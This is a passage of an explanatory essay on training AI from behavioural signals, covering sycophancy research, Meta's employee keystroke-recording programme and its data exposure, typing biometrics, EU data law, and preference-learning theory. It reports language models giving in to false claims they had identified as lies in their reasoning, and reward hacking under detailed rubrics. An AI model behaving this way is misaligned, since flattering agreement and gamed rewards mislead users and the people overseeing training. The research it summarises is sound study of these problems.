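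When the models gave in, their reasoning often still contained the correct position. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, they found this in 50 to 89% of the cases they analysed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors, although it had identified this as a lie in its reasoning.

Test results can also depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares four chatbots' answers to the same prompts in their public apps and through their programming interfaces, and finds different levels of sycophancy. Most people who give ratings use the apps, so tests through the programming interface may not accurately reflect the answers they see.

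Removing thumbs ratings from training would not be enough to eliminate sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But this training used fixed datasets, not a reward from users of a live chatbot, so the results don't establish how the thumbs reward affected GPT-4o.

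## Meta's recording of employees' keystrokes and mouse movements

Ratings, clicks and gaze can help a developer estimate which answers people like, and records of keystrokes and mouse movements can also teach a model how to do a job. In April 2026 Meta began collecting such records from its US employees' computers through its Model Capability Initiative (MCI). Many employees objected. Meta suspended the programme in June after staff across the company gained access to some of the data.

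### Learning from recorded actions

Meta wants to build agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. In an announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the company told staff that AI models "still lack some of the basic ways that humans use computers", such as choosing from dropdown menus. The internet has plenty of text about software but few recordings of people using it. In 2024 Alexandr Wang, who now heads Meta's superintelligence team, called lack of data the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities he wanted to build into models, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

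Models usually learn from recordings through imitation learning, in which each training example pairs what was on the screen with what the person did next. Suppose an employee receives a $480 invoice by email and has to enter it in an accounting program.

| Step | On the screen | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email with the invoice | Select "480.00" and press Ctrl+C |
| 2 | Email with the amount selected | Switch to the accounting program |
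| 3 | Empty invoice form | Click on the "Amount" box |
| 4 | Form with the cursor in "Amount" | Press Ctrl+V |
| 5 | Form with the amount filled in | Open the "Category" menu |
| 6 | List of categories | Choose "Travel" |
| 7 | Completed form | Click on "Submit" |

At each step the model receives the screen and the earlier actions, and assigns a probability to every possible next action. Training minimises

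$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the screen at step *t* and *a<sub>t</sub>* is what the employee did. If the model gives "Travel" a probability of 60% at step 6, that step adds 0.51 to the loss. If it gives "Travel" only 5%, the step adds 3.0. Language models learn to predict the next token in the same way. Meta has not explained how it used the MCI data, or whether it trained any model on them, so this is the general method and not necessarily Meta's.

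Clicks and keystrokes mean little without a record of what was on the screen. A click at the same position might submit a form in one program and delete it in another. Software can reveal less by recording the button's name instead of a picture of the screen, but a model that has to categorise an invoice as "Travel" still needs to know what the invoice was for. Much of the information that makes the recordings useful for training therefore also makes them sensitive.

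A well-known weakness of imitation is that small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time. After a mistake, it may face a screen that the skilled employee never reached, so the recordings contain no example of what to do. One recording of someone choosing the wrong category and correcting it could improve the agent more than another hundred recordings of the same flawless routine.

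In an interview filmed in late June, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that variety was "far more important than a high volume of the same thing", according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. If so, recording most of the US workforce all day was an inefficient way to get useful examples.

### Evidence of skill

The invoice recording is evidence of how to enter an invoice, but it doesn't show whether the employee thought the trip was worth $480, likes the accounting program, or would want an agent to press "Submit" without asking first. The employee may have chosen "Travel" only because company rules required it. A recording also has no rejected alternative, so it can't supply a preference pair. The loss treats whatever the employee did as correct, including detours and mistakes.

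The method therefore depends on recording people who are good at the task. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used this to justify recording employees. In leaked audio of a company meeting, he said that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's staff were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Intelligence matters more for deciding what to choose from a dropdown menu, and what to do afterwards, than for operating the menu, which most office workers can do.

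One employee analysed MCI's log files and wrote that they could be used to build a complete model of how a knowledge worker does their job, including which document to paste something into and what to do next. Reuters journalists Paul and Sterling reported her analysis on 29 May. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but did not answer questions about the details.

### From launch to suspension

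At launch, MCI recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and took occasional snapshots of the screen. When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop". He told employees worried about personal email that Gmail was among the approved applications and suggested not checking it at work. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people.

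In May, flyers calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in several US offices, as reported in The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). More than 1,600 employees that month signed the *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, which demanded that Meta stop collecting computer-use data from employees, contract workers and interns to train AI. The petitioners predicted that the software would inevitably capture social security numbers and health information, and warned of leaks.

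Paul and Sterling then found that the programme was larger than Meta had first described. It drew on more than 200 apps and websites and used so much data that some employees working from home reached their monthly internet limit within days.

In a memo on 2 June, Meta told staff that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in the AI unit, wrote in it that the company remained confident in its privacy protections but had heard employees' concerns, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report. Bosworth later said instead that Meta had expanded the opt-outs because it needed variety more than volume. He also called the option an "infinite pause", which doesn't match the memo's 30-minute limit.

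The leak that the petitioners had warned about came within weeks. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta discovered on 18 June that unauthorised people could access MCI data. Meta dealt with the problem within four hours, but the fix did not last. On 22 June, staff learned from an internal security notice that 45,000 database tables had been exposed. The tables included private conversations, transcriptions, performance data and the full text of prompts typed into AI systems. Meta suspended MCI the same day.

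Bosworth said there had been no outside breach. He said a researcher working with a processed form of the data had put it in the wrong place, and that Meta did not suspect bad intent. The company said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

In mid-September, Business Standard cited a Business Insider report that the programme was still suspended. Meta had not cancelled it, but had indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. By then more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition.

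### How Meta's safeguards held up

Meta argued mainly that agents need real examples of how people use computers. It said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data for any other purpose. Several of its assurances turned out to be incomplete or hard to check.

- Bosworth told employees in April that MCI had passed a privacy review. The petitioners wrote that nobody had shown them a completed one. After the exposure, Bosworth acknowledged that the programme had not met the standards set out in its review.
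- Zuckerberg told staff that "no human is looking at or watching" what they did on their computers, as Common Dreams reported in May. That may have been true of the intended use, but for a time in June any employee could have looked at some of the data.
- A spokesperson said that MCI's focus was how people interact with computers and not the content on their screens. The software nevertheless captured content, and the exposed tables contained private conversations.
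- Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews. In July, 26 employees sued the company, alleging that it had used keystroke and activity-monitoring data, among other things, to choose whom to lay off, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*. This is an allegation about monitoring data in general, so it is not evidence that Meta used MCI recordings for layoffs.

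An ordinary permissions mistake exposed the data, and the same could have happened with any large internal dataset. Such a mistake can do more damage when the dataset contains more, so data protection specialists recommend collecting as little as possible. For example, a company could pay volunteers to do set tasks with invented invoices on a separate computer. It would get fewer recordings and less natural behaviour, but the recordings would contain no tax returns or private messages.

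### Identifying people by their typing

Removing names from a behavioural record may not make it anonymous. People differ in how long they hold each key and how quickly they move to the next. The timings that Plank used as a training target for grammar can therefore also help identify the typist.

*TypeNet* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2021) trained a neural network on the typing of about 68,000 people and tested it on others. The network compared a new sample of 50 keystrokes, roughly one short sentence, with five earlier samples and judged whether the same person had typed them all. On physical keyboards its equal error rate was 2.2%, meaning that it could be set to wrongly reject 2.2% of samples from the right person and wrongly accept 2.2% of samples from other people.

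That is accurate enough to check a person's claimed identity, but less so for finding one person in a large group. Among 1,000 employees, a single sample would probably match the right person, but also about 22 others. Someone who types at work all day produces hundreds of such samples, and combining them would narrow the list. This is only possible if the dataset includes precise times for each key press. An agent learning to enter invoices has little need for these times, so a developer could round or delete them with little loss.

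Typing can also give hints about a person's characteristics and mood. *Soft Biometrics for Keystroke Dynamics* (Syed Idrus, Cherrier and colleagues, 2014) estimated people's sex, age group and handedness better than chance from how they typed set phrases. *Identifying Emotional States Using Keystroke Dynamics* (Epp, Lippold and Mandryk, 2011), a small field study, reported accuracies of 77 to 88% for states such as nervousness, sadness and tiredness. An employer might act on such estimates even though they are unreliable for any one person.

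### People who cannot refuse

A recording of one person's screen also captures information about other people. Meta told staff outside the United States that if they emailed or chatted with a US colleague who had MCI running, the software would capture the exchange. Those staff could not pause the recording on their colleague's computer. A customer whose complaint is open on an employee's screen, or a doctor whose letter the employee is reading, would also be recorded without being able to pause it. With eye tracking, by contrast, the person being recorded has normally agreed to it.

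A Meta employee who objected to the recording in April would have had to leave the job, during a round of layoffs. The IFLLM workers whose gaze and mouse movements Chang and colleagues recorded had chosen a paid task and could choose another. Meta's 30-minute pause helped with private tasks that employees could foresee, such as booking a medical appointment, but not with unexpected personal messages. The petitioners also alleged that executives could opt out when others could not.

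Carolan (2026), in *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, raises a separate objection about who benefits, which better security would not address. She cites the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, who uses the term "captured capital" for data that firms take from workers without free consent to automate their work. Meta treated the recordings as part of the job, but an employee hired to write software had not agreed to a salary that covered training a possible replacement.

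### Removing data from a trained model

Meta told employees that it would separate MCI data from information identifying them, and that it therefore could not look up or delete one person's data. The separation makes casual misuse harder, but it also means that employees who change their minds cannot withdraw their recordings. The recordings are still not anonymous, because a chat message may name the people in it.

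Deleting a recording is even harder after training. Each recording slightly changes many of the model's parameters, and later examples change the same parameters again, so the recording's effect isn't in a separate part that can be removed. The sure way to delete it is to retrain the model from a point before the recording was used. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that adjust the finished model with less computation, but it is difficult to prove that nothing remains. It is more practical to exclude someone's data before training starts, which requires a record of whose data they are. A developer can store that record separately, under stricter access rules, instead of destroying it.

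### What European data protection law requires

Paul and Sterling note that US workers have few legal protections against monitoring by their employer. The petitioners cited California's privacy law, which gives employees the right to know what a company collects about them, have it corrected or deleted, and limit its use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further, and Meta did not install MCI on computers in Europe.

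The GDPR permits monitoring at work only with a legal basis, which Article 6 requires for any use of personal data. One such basis is consent, which a person must give freely and can withdraw at any time. Under Recital 43, consent is not a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance of power between the two sides, and European regulators consider such an imbalance normal between employer and employee.

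Another basis is the company's legitimate interests, provided that the processing is necessary and people's own interests and rights do not outweigh them. In its *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, concluded that using software to log home workers' keystrokes and mouse movements was disproportionate and that an employer was very unlikely to be able to justify it on this basis. The opinion concerned monitoring workers, which was not Meta's purpose, but the intrusion is much the same.

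Article 5 poses two further obstacles. Data minimisation allows a company to collect only the data its purpose requires, and purpose limitation bars it from reusing data in a way that is incompatible with the reason for collecting them. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that feeding an employee's work chats into an AI model violates purpose limitation.

It is less clear whether the GDPR covers European messages that MCI captured on American computers. According to Sardeli, the answer could depend largely on whether the capture counts as incidental or as monitoring. Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main EU privacy regulator, that collecting EU employees' data was not part of the tool's "primary purpose", but the GDPR's definition of personal data does not depend on why a company collects it.

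The right to deletion in Article 17 has exceptions. Under Article 11, a company that cannot tell whose data it holds need not collect more information just to answer a deletion request. But it must be able to show that it cannot tell, and people can supply details that identify their own records. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024* accepts that when a model has been trained on unlawfully processed data, a regulator may order the deletion of the dataset or the model.

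### Typing and emotions under the AI Act

The GDPR gives biometric data extra protection only when the purpose of using it is to identify someone. It defines biometric data as data that comes from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. Typing rhythm used to verify a login would qualify for the extra protection, but the same timings used only to train an agent probably would not.

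The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, because it does not require that the data identify someone. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published that month, limit the ban to inferences from biometric data and give typing as an example. The ban covers a system that infers an employee's anger from how they press the keys, but not one that infers it only from the words they typed. It also does not cover detecting tiredness from typing, because the act does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. Article 5 also prohibits using biometric data to sort individuals by characteristics such as political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation.

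None of this prohibits recording keystrokes to teach an agent to fill in forms, and Meta did not describe MCI as a way to infer emotions. The ban matters more for the implicit feedback in earlier sections. A company that gave its European staff a chatbot and used their typing rhythm to detect frustration with the chatbot's answers would probably be breaking the law, even if its only aim was to improve those answers. The company could still ask staff whether an answer had helped.

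## What behaviour can and cannot show about people's values

Most of the methods described so far use behaviour to predict more behaviour, such as which answer a person will choose. Predicting choices is not enough to serve people's values, because people sometimes choose things that they regret or that harm others. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences", and developers who train on clicks or rankings usually treat them as people's real preferences.

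### Feedback as a choice among options

The most general argument for doing so comes from robotics. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which people make roughly in line with what they want. The probability of choosing option *c* is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

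where *r* is the reward the person has in mind and the sum covers all the options. The number β (unrelated to the drift penalty in RLHF) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and at very high values the person always picks the best. With two options and β at 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Behaviour | Assumed options | What the choice suggests |
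|---|---|---|
| Comparing two results | The two results | The chosen one is better |
| Demonstrating a task | Every way of doing the task | Few other ways are better |
| Improving the robot's plan | The original and the improved plan | The improved plan is better |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or letting it continue | Stopping is better than what it was about to do |

An edited draft fits the third row, and a user who stops a chatbot mid-answer fits the fourth. A long look at a word is harder to place because it shows effort rather than approval.

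Suppose a developer thinks a user is equally likely to want brevity or detail. If the user wants brevity, a short answer has a reward of 2 and a long one 0. If the user wants detail, the short answer has a reward of 0 and the long one 1. The user picks the short answer. With β at 1, the probability of this choice is 88% for someone who wants brevity and 27% for someone who wants detail. The developer's belief in brevity should therefore rise from 50% to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. A second short choice would raise it to 91%. If β were 0.1, the user's choices would be less reliable, and the first would raise it to only 54%.

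Since every signal becomes a probability, a developer can combine rankings, edits and interruptions in one estimate. But the calculation depends on knowing which options the user had. If the long answer never loaded, the user had nothing else to choose, and the belief should stay at 50%. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk of assuming the wrong options for any behaviour where nobody sees the list of options, which includes nearly all implicit feedback.

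### One behaviour, many possible goals

The formula also assumes that mistakes are random. Raters' mistakes are often systematic, as when they trust a confident tone, and the formula would count this habit as something they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a program could infer about people's goals if it knew nothing in advance about their errors.

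Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour by two unknowns, the person's goal and their planner. The planner is whatever turns the goal into actions, including all the person's biases. For example, the goal and planner together would explain why a user who shows a chatbot a business plan always prefers the flattering answer.

| Goal | How the user pursues it |
|---|---|
| To receive praise | Chooses well |
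| To learn the plan's faults | Mistakes praise for a sound assessment |
| None | Picks flattering answers out of habit |
| To avoid praise | Always picks the answer that serves the goal worst |

All four explanations predict the same choices. More generally, any goal is compatible with any behaviour, because for each goal, some planner would produce that behaviour. More observation doesn't help, since the proof holds even if the program is given what the person would do in every situation.

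Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The third explanation contains only this information and an empty goal, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. The fourth reverses both the goal and the planner of the first. The reversals cancel out and take hardly any extra code, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

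They also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the empty one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to specify the size of every such bias, which adds to its complexity.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the problem hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake, so they must share assumptions about human error that they did not learn from observation alone. A developer could build such assumptions into the program. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. This assumption rules out the fourth explanation, because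 reliably finding the worst answer saves no effort. It also gives more weight to choices that people made after longer thought.

The assumption does not rule out the first two explanations, though, which are the ones that matter for sycophancy. A busy person might want praise or might mistake it for a sound assessment. A developer could ask the user which is right, or measure how often praise misleads people on questions with known answers and assume that it misleads them as often elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves doubted that anyone could easily turn the idea of limited resources into a working model of human error.

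### When more use means less benefit

A person can also have conflicting wishes. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, someone scrolling through posts has an impulsive self and a considered self. Each post has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. After each post, it still wants more with probability *q*. While it does, a post is worth *v* on average, compared with *W* for whatever else the person could be doing. On average,

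$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{posts viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first part of each formula covers the posts that the considered self wanted. The second covers the extra posts viewed on impulse, each of which adds no value and subtracts *W*. If the expected benefit is negative, the person stays away altogether. The table uses the invented values *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

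| Change to the posts | *q* | *p* | Posts viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A company that counts only posts viewed cannot tell the second row from the third. It would see use rise as posts became more tempting, until the person suddenly quit. The company in this model wants its users to benefit and harms them only because it misreads their behaviour. More tempting posts may also be more valuable, in which case benefit can rise with use before it falls.

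The model is about streams of posts, but a chatbot that ends every answer with an enticing question could have the same effect. Either kind of change could also produce the continued use that Meta linked to heart reactions.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat what a person wants on reflection as the person's actual preferences. This is one of the added assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. It is usually reasonable, but it may not hold for people who believe, on reflection, that they should never relax.

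### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter, now called X, by comparing what its ranking promoted with what users said they wanted. Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of how likely a user was to reply to a tweet, repost it or linger on it, among other actions. In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown them and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

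The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

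Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones, so the behaviour used to rank them did contain some information about what users wanted. But for political tweets, users wanted the ranked ones less than the newest ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking, but the extra time didn't show that they wanted the political tweets it chose.

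Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets, about 20 in all, by that user's stated wishes. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards that side remained about as common. Stated wishes can thus be biased too, here towards people who already agree with the reader. There were few tweets to re-rank, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

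Newer data suggest that some kinds of behaviour reflect people's values better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026) asked 715 US users in autumn 2024 about values such as tradition and caring, and had a language model identify the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones X promoted tended to express values the user held less strongly (−0.15).

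In records from only 149 people, Epstein and colleagues found that likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, while replies hardly did. People may reply to a post because they object to it, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replies cause the mismatch. Still, a chatbot developer has reason to be careful about using conversation length as a signal, because some long conversations are arguments.

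### Adding up people who disagree

Even if every choice reflected a person's considered wishes, a reward model would have to combine many people's choices. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. Answer A benefits 60 people by 1 unit each and harms the other 40 by 5 units each, while B has no effect on anyone. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it about 0.41 above B. But A's average effect is (60 × 1 − 40 × 5)/100, or −1.4 units per person.

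If the 40 people lost only 0.5 each, A's average effect would be +0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the average from such comparisons, however many there are. Decision times might show how strong people's preferences are, but the evidence from people judging chatbot answers is discouraging so far.

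They call the problem hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but isn't given to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that advises US students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly harms the students who need them.

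When there are more than two answers, a reward model trained on people's comparisons may not rank the majority's favourite first. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with enough data and all pairs compared equally often, the model ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the others, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The model therefore ranks B first, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A.

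| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. Those 60 could put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Raters who understand the system therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

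Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so developers can see where judgements conflict. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Using a score from the low end of the predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

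A pessimistic score gives more influence to whoever objects most. That would protect the 40 people in the example, but it could also let a small group with extreme views block answers that nearly everyone finds useful. The comparisons cannot show whether it is fairer to give strong objectors this extra influence or to withhold it.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows how much people's preferences differ in practice. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about the participants' values or about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a sliding scale.

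The ranking of the models depended on whom the researchers asked. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice among the answers shown. The researchers also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were white Americans rather than a representative group, the average rating across the US sample seemed to rise, but non-white Americans were worse off.

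The participants were English-speaking online workers, and the models had to keep their answers to about 50 words, so the exact ranks mean little for current chatbots. A more lasting finding is that what people called important in a survey was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations or the task design may partly explain this. So asking people about their values in general cannot simply replace watching what they choose.

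### Standards for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. A preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another, not why, and a model would need the reasons to predict what the person would endorse in a new situation. People also have values that they can't always trade off against each other, such as when choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom. Giving each option a single score ranks them even if the person has no ranking.

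People's preferences also change, and sometimes adapt to an addictive or oppressive environment. An AI system that optimises for a person's current preferences may gain by making them easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore train AI systems to meet standards suited to their role, which the people affected should negotiate. For example, a student may want a tutoring program to write an essay, but a good tutor would help the student write it.

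They accept that learning a reward from preferences can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily weigh time against comfort. They also note that raters in RLHF usually judge how well an answer follows an instruction, not what would be best for their own lives. InstructGPT's contractors, who followed OpenAI's written instructions, were already judging answers by something like the standards of a role.

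Defenders of preferences have a strong argument that any standard for what a good assistant does must also rest on people's judgements, with the same errors and disagreements. Standards can also be paternalistic if the people who write them overrule users who know their own circumstances better. Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their statements, partly because people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear. Defenders can also improve the preferences by asking what a person would want if better informed.

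Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution. More information can correct a mistaken belief, but it doesn't settle which wishes to serve when someone's values themselves change. When people disagree, they propose seeking rules that people with different values can accept, rather than adding up everyone's scores. This seems like the right way to set the standard, but preferences are still useful for checking whether an answer meets it. For example, a student can say which of two explanations was clearer, even if the purpose of tutoring isn't the student's alone to decide.

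### Written principles and public deliberation

A written principle can cover cases where behaviour would be misleading. For example, a college adviser could follow a rule to mention financial aid to every student, even if most skip that part. People can also read a principle and object to it before training, which they can't do with the parameters of a reward model. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the developer then trains it on the revisions.

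Experience from 2025 and 2026 shows that writing down a principle is not enough to make a model follow it. The GPT-4o update was sycophantic even though its training rewarded following OpenAI's published rules. Sycophancy fell after OpenAI penalised it directly when training GPT-5. Detailed criteria can also lead to reward hacking, as when Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics led to longer answers.

Companies wrote most of these rules. PRISM's participants wrote instructions for an AI model in their own words, and common themes were factual accuracy, professionalism, a human manner and avoiding harm. People agree on broad themes like these more easily than on a particular answer. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) went further and used public input to train a language model.

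In public deliberation, unlike in separate questionnaires, people hear how a choice affects others and can change their minds. In the example of answers A and B, the 60 people who gain 1 might accept B once they learn that each of the others loses 5 under A. Kirk and colleagues note that group discussion may produce different results from collecting views one person at a time. But a discussion takes time, and its outcome depends on who takes part and whether the company must act on it.

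People can also jointly state objections that their behaviour would never show. Meta employees petitioned against the company's recording of their clicks and keystrokes, an objection that the recorded data would not have revealed.
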